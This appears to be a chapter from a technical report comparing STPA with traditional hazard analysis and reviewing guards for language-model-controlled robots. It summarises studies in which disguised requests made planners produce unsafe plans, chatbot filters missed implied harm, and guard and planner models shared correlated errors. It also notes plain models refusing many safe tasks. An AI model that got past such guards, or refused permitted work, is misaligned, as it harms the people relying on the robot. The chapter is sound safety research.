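EPRI's Bruce Geddes gave a diagram of the system to John Thomas and Blandine Antoine, two STPA researchers at MIT, without telling them about the event. Within three days they returned a list of ways the system could go wrong. The list included the actual cause, the delayed signal from the switch.

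This is good evidence that STPA can reveal an interaction hazard in advance, but it was one event, and the analysts were among the leading experts in the method. Their list also contained other possible causes, and a design team would have had to take this one seriously enough to correct it. Geddes told the committee that neither FMEA nor a fault tree would have shown the problem. The blind test covered only STPA, so this was an engineer's judgement. John Stetkar, a committee member, pointed out that designers of emergency diesel generators had learned about 50 years earlier to bypass protective functions of this kind. Someone with that experience might have spotted the problem with any method.

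EPRI's engineers doubted that any one method could be both complete and affordable, so they proposed combining several rather than replacing the others with STPA. They held to this in their later work. According to NRC's *Certification of the Minutes of the Meeting of the ACRS Subcommittee* (2015), they told the committee in November 2014 that no single method was sufficient.

### Putting unsafe commands into a fault tree

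Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, turned this advice into a procedure called HAZCADS (Hazards and Consequences Analysis for Digital Systems). Williams and Clark (2019) explain how it works in *Using Systems Theoretic Perspectives for Risk-Informed Cyber Hazard Analysis*. Analysts draw an STPA control structure, list the unsafe control actions, and build an ordinary fault tree of the hardware. They then insert each unsafe control action into the tree beside the hardware failure that would have the same effect. For example, "the controller opens the valve when it should not" goes next to "the valve sticks open". Finally, they solve the tree for its cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that produce the accident.

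In *Addressing Cyber Hazards in Nuclear Power Plants with Systems Theoretic-Informed Fault Trees*, Williams and Clark tried this on a fictional feedwater system for a nuclear plant. Their example is a laboratory rig that pumps water through a tank, and the accident is that the tank runs dry.

| Events in the cut set | Feedwater system | Water tank |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware failures only | 36 | 12 |
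| Hardware failures and unsafe control actions | 120 | 68 |
| Unsafe control actions only | 100 | 96 |
| Total | 256 | 176 |

The first row shows what an ordinary fault tree finds. The tank's ordinary tree joined a pump problem and a valve problem with an AND gate, because both had to occur. The enlarged tree showed that either the operator's computer or a network switch could cause both problems by itself. The tank therefore had less protection than the ordinary tree suggested, because commands to the pump and the valve passed through the same equipment.

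Adding events on both sides of an AND gate multiplies the combinations, so the rise from 36 cut sets to 256 does not mean that STPA found seven times as many hazards. If there are three ways to lose a pump and four ways to lose a valve, there are 12 pairs. Doubling these to six and eight adds only seven events but raises the number of pairs to 48. In the tank example, the number of events rose about fourfold, from 7 to 30, but the number of cut sets rose almost fifteenfold.

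Engineers can also use the enlarged tree to narrow their work. In the feedwater example, eight of the 18 digital components appeared in no cut set, so engineers studying only that accident can focus on the other ten. The eight may still matter for other accidents.

### Trials and field comparisons

In a larger trial, Thomas, Birla and colleagues taught STPA to NRC staff (*Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC*, 2021). Fifty-nine people attended at least some of the sessions. In workshops, groups of two to eight analysed two real control systems that had caused problems at nuclear plants. The groups could ask an expert about the method, but they did not know what the problems were. Every group found real flaws that the original designers and reviewers had overlooked.

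This result is less impressive because every system chosen contained a flaw that teams using standard methods had missed, so the comparison could only favour STPA. A fairer test would include designs in which FMEA or HAZOP had caught the flaw, to see whether STPA catches it too. The original teams also had to analyse whole systems, while the NRC groups had an exercise of limited scope and could expect there to be something worth finding.

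Comparisons in other fields favour STPA, but rarely on every point. *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security* summarises several of them. Two studies of autonomous ships concluded that STPA could cover the most important hazards. A study of mobile robots rated STPA above bowtie analysis, which draws an unwanted event between its causes and its consequences, but still recommended using both. Another study applied STPA, HAZOP, FMEA and a fourth method to automatic car brakes, and found advantages and disadvantages in each. The Finnish review by Teikari notes that in some systems STPA has found faults that traditional methods ignored.

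### Would another analyst write the same list?

If two analysts using the same method write different lists, the guard's rules depend on which analyst the company hired. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (2022), a study from the University of the Sunshine Coast in Australia, tested STPA and two other systems-based methods. It measured whether people reached the same results when they repeated an analysis, and how well their results matched a reference. STPA identified the most risks, but reliability and validity were only weak to moderate for all three methods. Agreement between different people would probably be lower, since they also differ in knowledge and experience.

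The study scored the lists with signal detection theory, which counts false alarms as well as hits and misses. False alarms matter for a method that produces long lists. Suppose the reference contains 50 risks. One analyst lists 40, of which 30 match the reference, and another lists 100, of which 40 match. The second finds 80 per cent of the risks instead of 60 per cent, but has 60 false alarms instead of 10, and someone has to check each of them.

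Some false alarms may be real risks missing from the reference. Dallat and Salmon tested Net-HARMS, one of the two other methods in the Australian study, in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*. Experts reviewed the participants' false alarms and found that these might be credible risks. Individual participants did poorly, but their pooled results were much better.

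Simple arithmetic shows why pooling can help. If each of four analysts independently finds 40 per cent of the hazards, the share that at least one of them finds is:

- 1 − 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.87

The gain is smaller if they tend to overlook the same hazards. Thomas and colleagues similarly observed in the workshops that teams of about four or more gave the most consistent results, though this was not a measured rate of agreement. The NRC staff were more cautious, noting that an STPA depends on the competence of the people who do it and that the agency had no criteria for judging that competence.

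### Language models as analysts

Working through every command is tedious, so it is an obvious job for a language model. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built a tool in which a model first writes the losses, the hazards and the control structure in its own words. The program then creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, command and the four types of unsafe control action. Three controllers with four commands each would have 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 slots. The model must fill each slot with an unsafe control action or explain why none applies. With models from five companies, the tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system.

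The slots prevent the model from skipping a type, as a tired analyst might, but they don't catch mistakes made in earlier steps. If the model leaves a controller out of the control structure, the program creates no slots for it, and the finished analysis looks just as complete.

Tetteh and colleagues also had trouble comparing the lists from different models. They first matched entries by identifier and found no agreement, because the models had named the same controllers differently. They switched to counting shared words, and a check that compared meanings raised the match rates by a further 43 to 61 percentage points. The measured agreement depended heavily on how they matched the entries, as it did when auditors compared two defence contractors' hazard lists. Even real agreement between models could mislead, since models trained on similar texts may overlook the same hazards.

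The choice of model made a large difference. In one test, the tool analysed its own design, and the researchers counted how many of their safety principles for such tools appeared in the result. Two of Anthropic's Claude models together recovered 18 of the 21 principles for writing an analysis and all eight for the software around it. A weaker pair of models recovered 12 of the 21 and three of the eight. A program did the counting by searching for certain wordings, so the count shows whether a topic came up but not whether the analysis was right.

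Language models also make errors that a human analyst is less likely to make, such as citing a safety standard that does not exist. The tool therefore checks the analysis automatically and withholds the report if it finds errors. An engineer can override this but must record a reason. The checks cover form, such as vague wording and missing links between a hazard and its constraint. They cannot detect that the description of a warehouse leaves out the forklift trucks.

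### Four complete types, one incomplete list

The main objection to STPA as a remedy for incomplete hazard lists is that it also produces a list. In response, its developers rely partly on the STPA handbook's claim that the four types of unsafe control action are provably complete. At the NRC meeting, Thomas said that the types come from control theory and that it is therefore logically impossible to identify an unsafe command that fits none of them.

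The claim is sound for what it covers, because a command can go wrong only in the following ways. If the controller does not give a command that the situation requires, the action belongs to the first type. If it does give the command, the command can be wrong for the situation, right but given at the wrong time, or given at the right time but last too long or not long enough.

But a type can cover so much that it hardly helps the analyst. "Provided" includes a brake applied when nobody wanted it and a brake applied twice as hard as intended. HAZOP has a separate guide word, "more", for the second case. Dennis Bley, another member of the NRC committee, said that STPA's types were very close to HAZOP's guide words. Thomas agreed, but said that HAZOP's words came from experience and STPA's types from theory. The theory guarantees that every unsafe command fits one of the types, but an analyst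 may still fail to think of the command.

The types also apply only to commands, situations and hazards that the analyst has already written down. EPRI's analysis of the emergency pump shows how much this leaves open. One command was to open the governor valve further. This valve regulates the turbine's steam, and it was the one that the protective rule closed during the test. The table for this command used five variables:

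| Variable | Possible values |
|---|---|
| State of the plant | 2 |
| Valve position | 3 |
| Turbine speed | 3 |
| Water flow | 3 |
| Start signal received | 2 |

The five variables make 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 108 situations. If the analyst had left out the start signal, the table would have had 54 rows, and the analyst could have judged every row correctly for all four types of unsafe control action. But no row would have separated a turbine that was speeding up before the signal from one that was speeding up after it, the difference that mattered in the real event. Nothing in the shorter table would have shown that a variable was missing. The Bristol team's categories for a robot's surroundings had the same weakness.

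In his reply to the committee, Thomas made a more modest claim than completeness. He said a fault tree gives the analyst a box and a choice between AND and OR, with little guidance on what to put underneath, while STPA shows an experienced engineer what to consider next. The blind test supports this view of STPA as a better prompt. An engineer who starts from commands has a reason to consider what happens when a signal arrives late, but one who starts from a parts list may not. A guard whose rules come from an STPA may therefore cover more interaction hazards, though not all of them.

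### Long tables and missing probabilities

Stetkar told the committee that STPA was "nothing more than a truth table" and that a person still had to judge every row. If a table had billions of rows, he said, the analyst would lose interest by the 38th. Thomas answered that the table was only half of the method and analysts could merge rows. For instance, if the water flow is already too high, the valve's position may make no difference to the answer. Merging rows cut the pump's table to about seven.

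Merging rows makes the work manageable, but it requires the analyst to decide which differences don't matter. The pump's designers in effect made such a decision when they assumed the turbine would always start from rest. An analyst who merged "at rest" with "turning slowly" before judging the rows would have repeated their mistake. Judging the rows first and merging them afterwards is safer, but it saves less work.

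STPA also gives no probabilities, so it does not help engineers decide which hazards are likely enough to need a guard. HAZCADS does not fill this gap. Williams and Clark gave every unsafe control action a probability of one to sort the water tank's cut sets, using the number as a label rather than an estimate.

One defence is that nobody has good probabilities for software errors anyway. The NRC's 2014 minutes describe an attempt to measure them by putting a test reactor's control system through 10,000 simulated accidents. The system did not send the shutdown signal in one of them, and the researchers could not reproduce the error when they repeated that case about 100 times. A rate of one in 10,000 would be an uncertain estimate even if the simulated accidents resembled real ones, and the test did not cover failures of the hardware or operating system.

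That defence does not apply to leaking valves and worn brakes, for which operators often have years of records. STPA users who ignore such records give up useful information. The NRC staff regarded STPA and probabilistic risk assessment as complementary, and some analysts now try to use them together. Koivisto (2025) does so in *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* for the backup cooling system of a refuelling pool at the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland.

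### Who ran the comparisons

Much of the favourable evidence comes from people with a stake in STPA. Thomas helped develop the method, was one of the two analysts in the blind test and led the NRC trial. *STPA vs. HAZOP vs. FTA vs. FMEA* (Thomas, 2020) compares the methods on a cooling system and states that the STPA results were selected to show the differences. Leveson and colleagues compared STPA with the aviation industry's standard safety process and found that STPA identified hazards the process had omitted. Even the Stuttgart experiment was not fully independent, since Abdulkhaleq and Wagner published an extension of STPA with Leveson in the same year.

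This does not make the findings wrong. The students did not know the researchers' hypotheses, and Geddes went to his first STPA workshop as a sceptic. But people who want a method to succeed can favour it without meaning to, through their choice of examples, the quality of the training or the way they count results. The Australian study, which came from outside the group that developed STPA, reported the least favourable results for the method.

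The *STPA Primer*, an introduction to the method, replies that few traditional methods have been scientifically evaluated either, although most are more than 50 years old. That is largely true, so a lack of independent trials is no reason to prefer FMEA, but it doesn't strengthen the evidence for STPA. Better evidence would come from having independent teams analyse the same unfamiliar designs in equal time. The examiners would know which flaws later caused trouble and would also count false alarms.

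## Guards beneath robots that take open-ended instructions

HAZOP and STPA both need a list to work through. The list for the airport robot had five use cases and 47 messages, and the list for the delivery robot's guard had a single command. Analysts have no such list for a household robot that follows instructions in ordinary language, because its owners will think up most of its tasks after the analysis is over.

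Engineers build these robots in two main ways. In one, a language model receives an instruction such as "tidy the kitchen" and plans steps such as "go to the table" and "pick up the cup", which the robot's other software carries out. In the other, a vision-language-action model turns camera images and the instruction directly into movements. Both are open-ended controllers, meaning their designers did not fix the tasks or plans in advance.

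### A table that keeps growing

Analysts can still list the robot's basic commands, of which there may be only a dozen, but they cannot finish listing the situations in which each command is dangerous. If a home contains 200 kinds of object, the command "put X on Y" covers 200 × 199, or 39,800, ordered pairs. At a minute per pair, one analyst could judge them all in about 17 weeks. But each new kind of object the owners bring home adds at least 400 pairs, and whether a pair is dangerous may depend on something else, such as whether the heater is on.

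Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, describe dangers such as leaving a blanket on a space heater, serving peanuts to someone with an allergy, and handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old, and they consider it infeasible to list them all. The Bristol team had a similar problem listing what its robot waiter might meet outside its task, but they knew what the task was.

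### Hazards that need no task list

Some safety rules work without a list of the robot's tasks. A speed limit applies whether the robot is fetching a drink or looking for the cat. SMOF's proofs assume nothing about the controller, so they still hold when the controller is a language model. *open questions in physical ai safety* calls this kind of protection action safety and describes it as mostly independent of the model, in contrast to decision safety, which concerns whether an action was right in its context.

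The difference lies in what a guard has to find out:

| Rule | What the guard must find out |
|---|---|
| Stay below 1 metre per second | Wheel speed |
| Press with less than 100 newtons | Force at the gripper |
| Stay out of the stairwell | Position on a map |
| Keep off wet floors | What a warning sign means and how far the wet patch extends |
| Carry no open drink over electronics | What the cup holds and what is beneath it |
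| Pour no boiling water on anyone | Whether a mug or a hand is under the spout |

Ordinary sensors can supply the first three. The others depend on what objects are and what they are for. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* illustrates this with the kettle, since the robot makes the same movement whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand.

Hazards that depend on meaning also call for different interventions. *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (2026) compares two cases. A robot that would carry coffee over a laptop can carry the cup around it instead. Heating a metal cup in a microwave is unsafe whatever route the robot takes, so the guard has to block the task.

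Even the physical rules depend partly on what the robot is handling. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which a robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, and the water tilted by 22 degrees and spilled. When the controller allowed for the liquid's movement, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and the water tilted by only 5 degrees. The gentler stop has to begin earlier, so a guard has to distinguish a full cup from an empty one to set its trigger. If the drink is hot, a spill could burn someone nearby.

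### Checking only the wording

An obvious way to guard an open-ended controller is to filter its instructions. In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) tested three such filters, all developed for chatbots, on tasks for a simulated kitchen robot. They varied only the reason given for each task, from harmless to openly harmful. The filters flagged 92 to 98 per cent of the openly harmful requests. When the wording only implied the harm, the filters flagged at most 6 per cent, although human readers recognised it in 82 per cent. One of the two robot models completed the task about 95 per cent of the time, whatever reason was given.

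When the researchers made the filters more sensitive, most had to flag about 10 per cent of harmless instructions to stop more than half of the requests with implied harm. No filter that checks only wording can help when the person means well and does not realise that the cup is metal. The three designs below therefore also use information about the scene.

### RoboGuard: from general rules to constraints on a plan

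*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, which checks a language model's plan before the robot carries it out. Engineers supply a description of what the robot can do and a few general rules beforehand. The experiments used three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid areas that may be hazardous.

While the robot works, its mapping software maintains a world model, which records the places and objects it has found and how they connect. A second language model, separate from the planner, applies each general rule to this map and writes the result in linear temporal logic. If the map contains a corridor, a laboratory and a building site, one constraint might be:

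- always: do not go to the building site

Ordinary software then translates the plan into the same notation and checks it step by step against the constraints. A plan to go down the corridor to the laboratory passes. If a plan includes the building site, RoboGuard rejects it and returns only its own constraints. The researchers prove that the output satisfies the constraints whatever the planner proposed. Their proof, like SMOF's proofs, takes the constraints as given.

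People can word a harmful request so that a planner carries it out despite its training to refuse. That wording cannot directly influence the guard's language model, which never receives the user's instructions.

In simulations of a laboratory, an office floor and an outdoor area, the researchers tried each kind of harmful request 210 times. The baseline was the same planner without a guard.

| Harmful request | Unsafe plans without RoboGuard | Unsafe plans with RoboGuard |
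|---|---|---|
| Stated directly | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Disguised with a standard template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Disguised by an automated method | 92.3% | 2.3% |

The rate rose to 5.2 per cent when the automated method had access to the guard's internal state. In trials with a physical wheeled robot, all the disguised requests succeeded without the guard and none did with it.

RoboGuard did not refuse any of the ten safe tasks, in simulation or on the robot. But these tasks involved finding objects and inspecting harmless areas, so they hardly tested the limits of the rules. Ten tasks is also a small sample, since a guard that refused one safe task in five would still have about a one in nine chance of allowing all ten.

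Since the software always enforces the constraints, the remaining unsafe plans came from constraints that were missing or wrong. To write the right constraints, the guard's model sometimes had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. In a separate test in the office, the rate of unsafe plans was 4.3 per cent when the model reasoned step by step and 12.8 per cent when it wrote the constraints straight away. The rate rose to 25.7 per cent when it wrote them straight away with a setting that made its output more random.

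### CORE: rules inferred from camera images

RoboGuard relies on engineers for its rules and on mapping software for its view of the scene. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard called CORE that needs neither specific rules nor a map. It receives a broad instruction to behave safely and infers the details from the robot's camera.

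A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, picks out the things in each image that matter for safety and pairs each with one of four relations: on, near, around or between. For example, the floor is safe to be *on*, but the area *around* a wet-floor sign and the space *between* traffic cones in a row are unsafe.

Other software then finds these areas in the image and uses depth measurements to map them onto a grid of 20-centimetre squares. A square counts as safe if at least half of the observations in it are safe, so the robot would still be allowed to enter a square that looked unsafe in four observations out of ten.

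The last stage uses a control barrier function, a formula that limits how fast the robot may approach the edge of the safe area. If h is the distance to the nearest edge in metres, the rule in the experiments was:

- speed towards the edge ≤ 0.25 × h metres per second

The robot may approach the edge at up to 0.5 metres per second from two metres away, but at only 0.1 metres per second from 40 centimetres. CORE changes the controller's command only as much as needed to keep to this limit. Standing still always satisfies the limit, so CORE always has a permitted command, though stopping is not safe everywhere.

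The researchers tested CORE in a simulated warehouse, hospital and residential area. On half of the trips, the controller's goal led the robot into a hazard that obstacle avoidance would not keep it out of, such as an area closed off by cones.

| Guard | Unsafe trips prevented | Safe trips completed |
|---|---|---|
| CORE | 28 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| CORE, with the correct rules supplied by people | 29 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
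| Rules written beforehand by a language model | 5 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Obstacle avoidance only | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

The third row comes close to a direct test of a hazard list written in advance, and the list did badly. But a language model wrote the list without any information about the site, so human analysts who had visited the warehouse would probably have done better. The 60 trips also covered only 12 different tasks, each repeated five times.

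On a four-legged robot in a real laboratory, CORE prevented 13 of 15 unsafe trips and completed 13 of 15 safe ones. Obstacle avoidance alone prevented none of the unsafe trips and completed all the safe ones. In one of CORE's failures, the model's rule was too strict and blocked a safe trip. The others happened because the software misidentified objects or got their locations wrong. Both in simulation and on the robot, CORE enforced every rule that was correct and in the right place.

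The guard was slow. Its vision-language model took 4.1 seconds to process an image, whereas the workshop robot's guard responded in a tenth of a second. A robot moving at half a metre per second travels about 2 metres in 4.1 seconds. In two of the simulated trips, the vision-language model missed a hazard at a critical moment and identified it too late. A smaller model took 2.2 seconds but correctly identified unsafe areas in only 67 per cent of test images, compared with 85 per cent for the larger one.

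CORE has a weaker mathematical guarantee than SMOF. The researchers calculate that at least 90 per cent of trips will avoid every unsafe area, provided their estimate of how often the model detects hazards is right.

### SafeGate: a hazard analysis for each instruction

The guard most like a traditional hazard analysis is SafeGate, from Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*. It carries out a new analysis for every instruction. A language model receives the instruction, a description of the scene, any known facts about the person the robot is serving, and the robot's limits. It then looks for hazards at three levels: the task itself, the surroundings and the person. At each level it considers four types:

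- physical harm
- psychological harm
- tasks beyond the robot's abilities
- dangerous after-effects, such as an object left where someone may trip over it

The model estimates how severe each hazard is and whether anything can prevent it. It also lists missing information that could change the answer.

SafeGate then looks for a matching template in a hazard library, which the researchers wrote with guidance from the international safety standard for personal care robots. Each template contains the conditions that prevent one type of hazard. The decision itself follows fixed rules and uses no language model. The first rule that applies decides:

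| What the analysis found | Decision |
|---|---|
| A severe hazard that nothing can prevent | Reject the task |
| A severe hazard that may not be preventable | Ask the user for information |
| A hazard with no matching template | Ask the user to create a template |
| Critical information missing, or doubt about a critical hazard | Ask the user for information |
| None of these | Authorise the task |

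If SafeGate authorises a task, it combines the conditions from the matching templates into a contract. Some conditions must hold throughout the task, some only before a particular action, and some stop the robot if they become true. Software checks the plan against the contract before the robot moves and again while it works. After any violation, the robot halts and accepts no further actions.

The researchers compared SafeGate with four alternatives on a benchmark of 230 written tasks. Two were general language models that they simply asked for a decision. The other two, SELP and RoboGuard, check constraints and cannot ask questions. SafeGate, SELP and RoboGuard all used GPT-4o as their language model.

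| Method | Unsafe tasks accepted | Safe tasks not accepted |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 0% | 7.2% |
| GPT-4o alone | 0% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 0% | 88.0% |
| SELP | 26% | 14.5% |
| RoboGuard | 39% | 25.3% |

Like SafeGate, the language models on their own accepted no unsafe tasks, but they held up many safe ones, far more than SafeGate did. However, the benchmark contained only 100 unsafe tasks, so a guard that accepts 3 per cent of unsafe tasks would still have about a 5 per cent chance of accepting none of them.

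RoboGuard accepted 39 per cent of unsafe tasks in SafeGate's benchmark but allowed at most 5.2 per cent of unsafe plans in its own developers' main simulation tests. The two figures measure different things. RoboGuard's developers mainly tested people's attempts to make a robot do obvious harm, which RoboGuard's three rules cover. Many tasks in SafeGate's benchmark are dangerous because of who receives an object or what the instruction leaves out. SafeGate's developers built the benchmark, so it may suit their categories of hazard. A guard's error rate on one set of tasks is therefore a poor guide to its error rate on another, which is a serious problem for a robot whose tasks nobody can list.

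SafeGate did less well on ambiguous tasks, where the right response was to ask for clarification. One instruction, for example, was to bring "the bottle from the fridge" to someone in the bedroom, but it did not specify what the bottle contained. SafeGate asked for clarification in only 28.3 per cent of the ambiguous tasks, while GPT-4o alone did so in 91.3 per cent.

In a separate simulation, SafeGate blocked all 30 hazardous tasks, while RoboGuard authorised 28 of them. But the set contained no safe tasks, so a guard that refused everything would have scored as well as SafeGate. Obi and colleagues also describe the results of trials on a physical robot but give no rates.

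The request for a new template leaves the hazard analysis to the user. Obi and colleagues accept that no library can anticipate every hazard in a home, and their design at least makes some gaps visible. But a user who wants a cup of tea may write a poor template just to get the robot moving. The request also appears only if the language model has identified the hazard. If it hasn't, SafeGate has nothing to match with the library and may authorise the task.

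### Where the dependence has gone

None of the three guards needs a complete list of hazards for every task, but each depends on someone getting other things right, including its general rules or categories. RoboGuard's three rules cover privacy, injury and hazardous areas but not property, so a plan to carry coffee over a laptop might break none of them. CORE can express a hazard only as an area of space. It can keep a robot away from a microwave, but its four relations cannot express that the cup must not be metal.

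The guard also depends on perception. In one test of RoboGuard, the robot was instructed to find a person and collide with them. At first the map contained no people, so the guard produced no constraint and let the robot explore. When the robot detected someone, the guard added a constraint in time to prevent the collision. If the mapping software had missed that person, the guard would not have added the constraint.

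Tsai and colleagues give a less obvious example, in which a robot has to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm can stay clear of the pitcher and still pull it off the table. A guard that identifies the lamp and the pitcher but misses the cord will allow the movement. They also point out that the planner, the guard and the controller can each work as designed and still fail together if all three use the same outdated picture of the room. In Leveson's terms, this would be an interaction accident.

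The planner and the guard may also share a language model, as in RoboGuard's experiments, where both used GPT-4o. The results show that the guard can still resist a disguised request that misleads the planner, because the guard never receives the request. Withholding the request does not help if the model has never learned that a certain combination of objects is dangerous.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they come from the same developer or share a base architecture. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often two models both accept the same false claim. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the rate is:

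- p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose a planner mistakes 10 per cent of dangerous actions for safe ones and the guard mistakes 5 per cent. If their errors are independent, the guard catches 95 per cent of the planner's errors, and both miss 0.5 per cent of dangerous actions. If the planner makes every mistake that the guard makes, the guard catches only half of the planner's errors, and both miss 5 per cent of dangerous actions.

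Using a guard from a different developer helps less than one might expect. With one method, Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. In the example above, the lower correlation reduces shared errors only from about 2.9 to 2.2 per cent. With the same method, both models accepted a false claim 9.8 per cent of the time when they came from the same family and 8.9 per cent when they came from different families. With another method, the rate rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. They tested the models on true and false statements, not robot plans, so the figures may differ for robots.

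Newer models will probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o, a 2024 model. But the 2025 study also found that errors are more strongly correlated among more accurate models. As models improve, the planner and the guard may share a larger proportion of the mistakes that remain.

### Is such a guard still simple enough to trust?

Engineers originally used guards because they could examine a guard far more thoroughly than the controller. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes the classical arrangement, in which a verified safety controller takes over when an uncertified one puts safety at risk. CORE as a whole does not fit this description, because it contains a vision-language model with 27 billion parameters and a second neural network that finds objects in images, neither of which anyone can inspect the way they would a speed sensor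 or a brake.

RoboGuard's plan checker, CORE's speed formula and SafeGate's decision rules are still simple enough to verify, and CORE's developers found no enforcement failures. But these parts enforce rules that a language model has just written. On the airport robot, people wrote the rules once, discussed them with the manufacturer and tested them for conflicts. CORE produces new rules every few seconds, and nobody reviews them before they take effect.

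One can reply that human analysts also make mistakes and never see the room the robot is in. CORE's results support this, since rules based on the actual scene prevented 28 unsafe trips and rules written beforehand prevented five. A guard that is usually right about wet floors is better than one that cannot detect them. Sinha and colleagues suggest that guards for general-purpose robots may have to be "safety generalists", which understand safety across the robot's full range of tasks. But such a guard is no longer simple, and engineers have to justify their trust in it with test results instead of a proof.

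Engineers can combine the two kinds of guard by keeping a fixed guard for speed, force and forbidden zones on its own hardware and adding a contextual guard above it. Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond alignment*, likewise call for context-aware layers of protection. The contextual guard should be able to tighten the fixed limits but never loosen them. If the contextual guard misses a wet floor, the robot may still slip, but the fixed guard will limit its speed.

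The contextual guard can also treat missing information as a reason for caution. In an example from Tsai and colleagues, a robot wiping up paint is interrupted while rinsing the cloth. They propose that the robot should not use the cloth on a chair until it has evidence that the cloth is clean, even if "cleaned" appears in its task record. This is a step towards guards that permit only what someone has cleared. It makes the robot safer, but the robot will stop or ask questions more often.

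### What STPA offers for learned controllers

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, point out that an AI may operate exactly as it was trained and still create a hazard. Leveson makes the same argument about ordinary software, and it applies even more strongly to AI. Engineers can compare a brake's behaviour with its written specification, but a trained model has only its training examples and objectives, so nobody can say clearly whether it "failed" when it put a blanket on a heater. STPA avoids this question because analysts only have to decide whether the action was unsafe in that situation.

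STPA can also make part of the problem finite again, because a guard has few commands of its own even if the robot has unlimited tasks. CORE's main command, in effect, is to close an area to the robot. The four types of unsafe control action give entries such as these for a wet floor:

| Type | Unsafe control action | Possible cause with no failed part |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The guard leaves the wet floor open | The sign faces away from the camera |
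| Provided | The guard closes a dry corridor that the robot must leave to let a stretcher through | A reflection looks like a puddle |
| Too late | The guard closes the floor after the robot has driven onto it | The model takes four seconds per image |
| Stopped too soon | The guard reopens the floor while it is still wet | Someone moves the sign, and new observations outnumber the old ones |
| Applied too long | The guard keeps the floor closed after it has dried | Old observations still outnumber the new ones |

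These entries apply whatever task the robot is doing. They also lead to specific questions for the designers, such as how long the grid should keep an old observation. However, analysts still need to know about wet floors, and they would need another table for hot pans. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that no hazard analysis method, including STPA, is guaranteed to find every hazard. They did not compare STPA with other methods.

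Analysts also have to look beyond the robot itself, because the cause of a dangerous action may lie much earlier, for instance in training images that contained no wet floors. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with machine learning, many of them vehicles and robots. All but two of the papers modelled only the system in operation. *RL-STPA* (2026) notes that the steps of STPA correspond clearly to engineered components but need reinterpreting for trained neural networks.

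Qi and colleagues therefore propose an extension, DeepSTPA, which adds control loops for collecting data, training the model and testing it, and they demonstrate it on an automatic emergency brake. In this analysis, the developers are controllers too. One of their commands is to release a new version of the model, and they get feedback from the test results. That command matters a great deal for a guard like RoboGuard or CORE, because a new version of the language model can change the guard's rules overnight without anyone touching the robot.

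## Guards that allow only what has been cleared, and checks on their assumptions

Most of the guards described so far block conditions that someone has identified as dangerous and allow everything else. With a permit-only guard, analysts decide in which conditions the machine may work, and the guard stops or restricts it in all others. It can therefore protect against hazards that nobody thought of, as long as they lie outside the permitted conditions.

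### What each kind of guard leaves open

Let U be all the situations a machine could meet, H the hazardous ones, L the hazards on the analysts' list and P the situations they have cleared. Assume for now that both guards recognise every situation correctly and always have a safe intervention.

- Hazards a blocking guard leaves open: H \ L (hazards missing from the list)
- Hazards a permit-only guard leaves open: H ∩ P (hazards inside the permitted set)
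- Function a permit-only guard gives up: (U \ H) \ P (safe situations that nobody has cleared)

Suppose a robot could meet 1,000 kinds of situation, of which 100 are hazardous, and the analysts list 85 of these. A guard that blocks only the listed hazards misses the other 15. A second guard allows only situations the analysts have cleared, and they clear 600 of the 915 unlisted ones. If the overlooked hazards are spread evenly, about 10 of the 15 will be among the 600. The second guard therefore blocks 310 of the 900 safe situations to avoid five more hazards, which is a poor tradeoff.

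The permitted set is smaller, however, so the analysts can examine it more closely. Suppose a second look reveals seven of the ten hazards. A blocking guard could use the same findings, so the fair comparison is between the second and fourth rows:

| Guard | Hazards left open | Safe situations lost |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the 85 listed hazards | 15 | 0 |
| Blocks 92 after the second look | 8 | 0 |
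| Permits 600 situations | 10 | 310 |
| Permits 593 after the second look | 3 | 310 |

The last column can overstate how much the guard limits the robot's work. If the 310 lost situations take up only 4 per cent of the robot's working time, it loses about 19 minutes of an eight-hour shift. But unusual situations are the reason for having a robot that searches collapsed buildings.

Permit-only guards have a bigger advantage in surroundings that change. If 100 new kinds of situation appear and ten are hazardous, a blocking guard allows all ten until someone lists them. A permit-only guard blocks each of the 100 until it is cleared, so it also keeps the robot out of the 90 safe ones. In a home, a person or a language model would have to clear each new object the owners bring in.

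### How a guard can recognise cleared conditions

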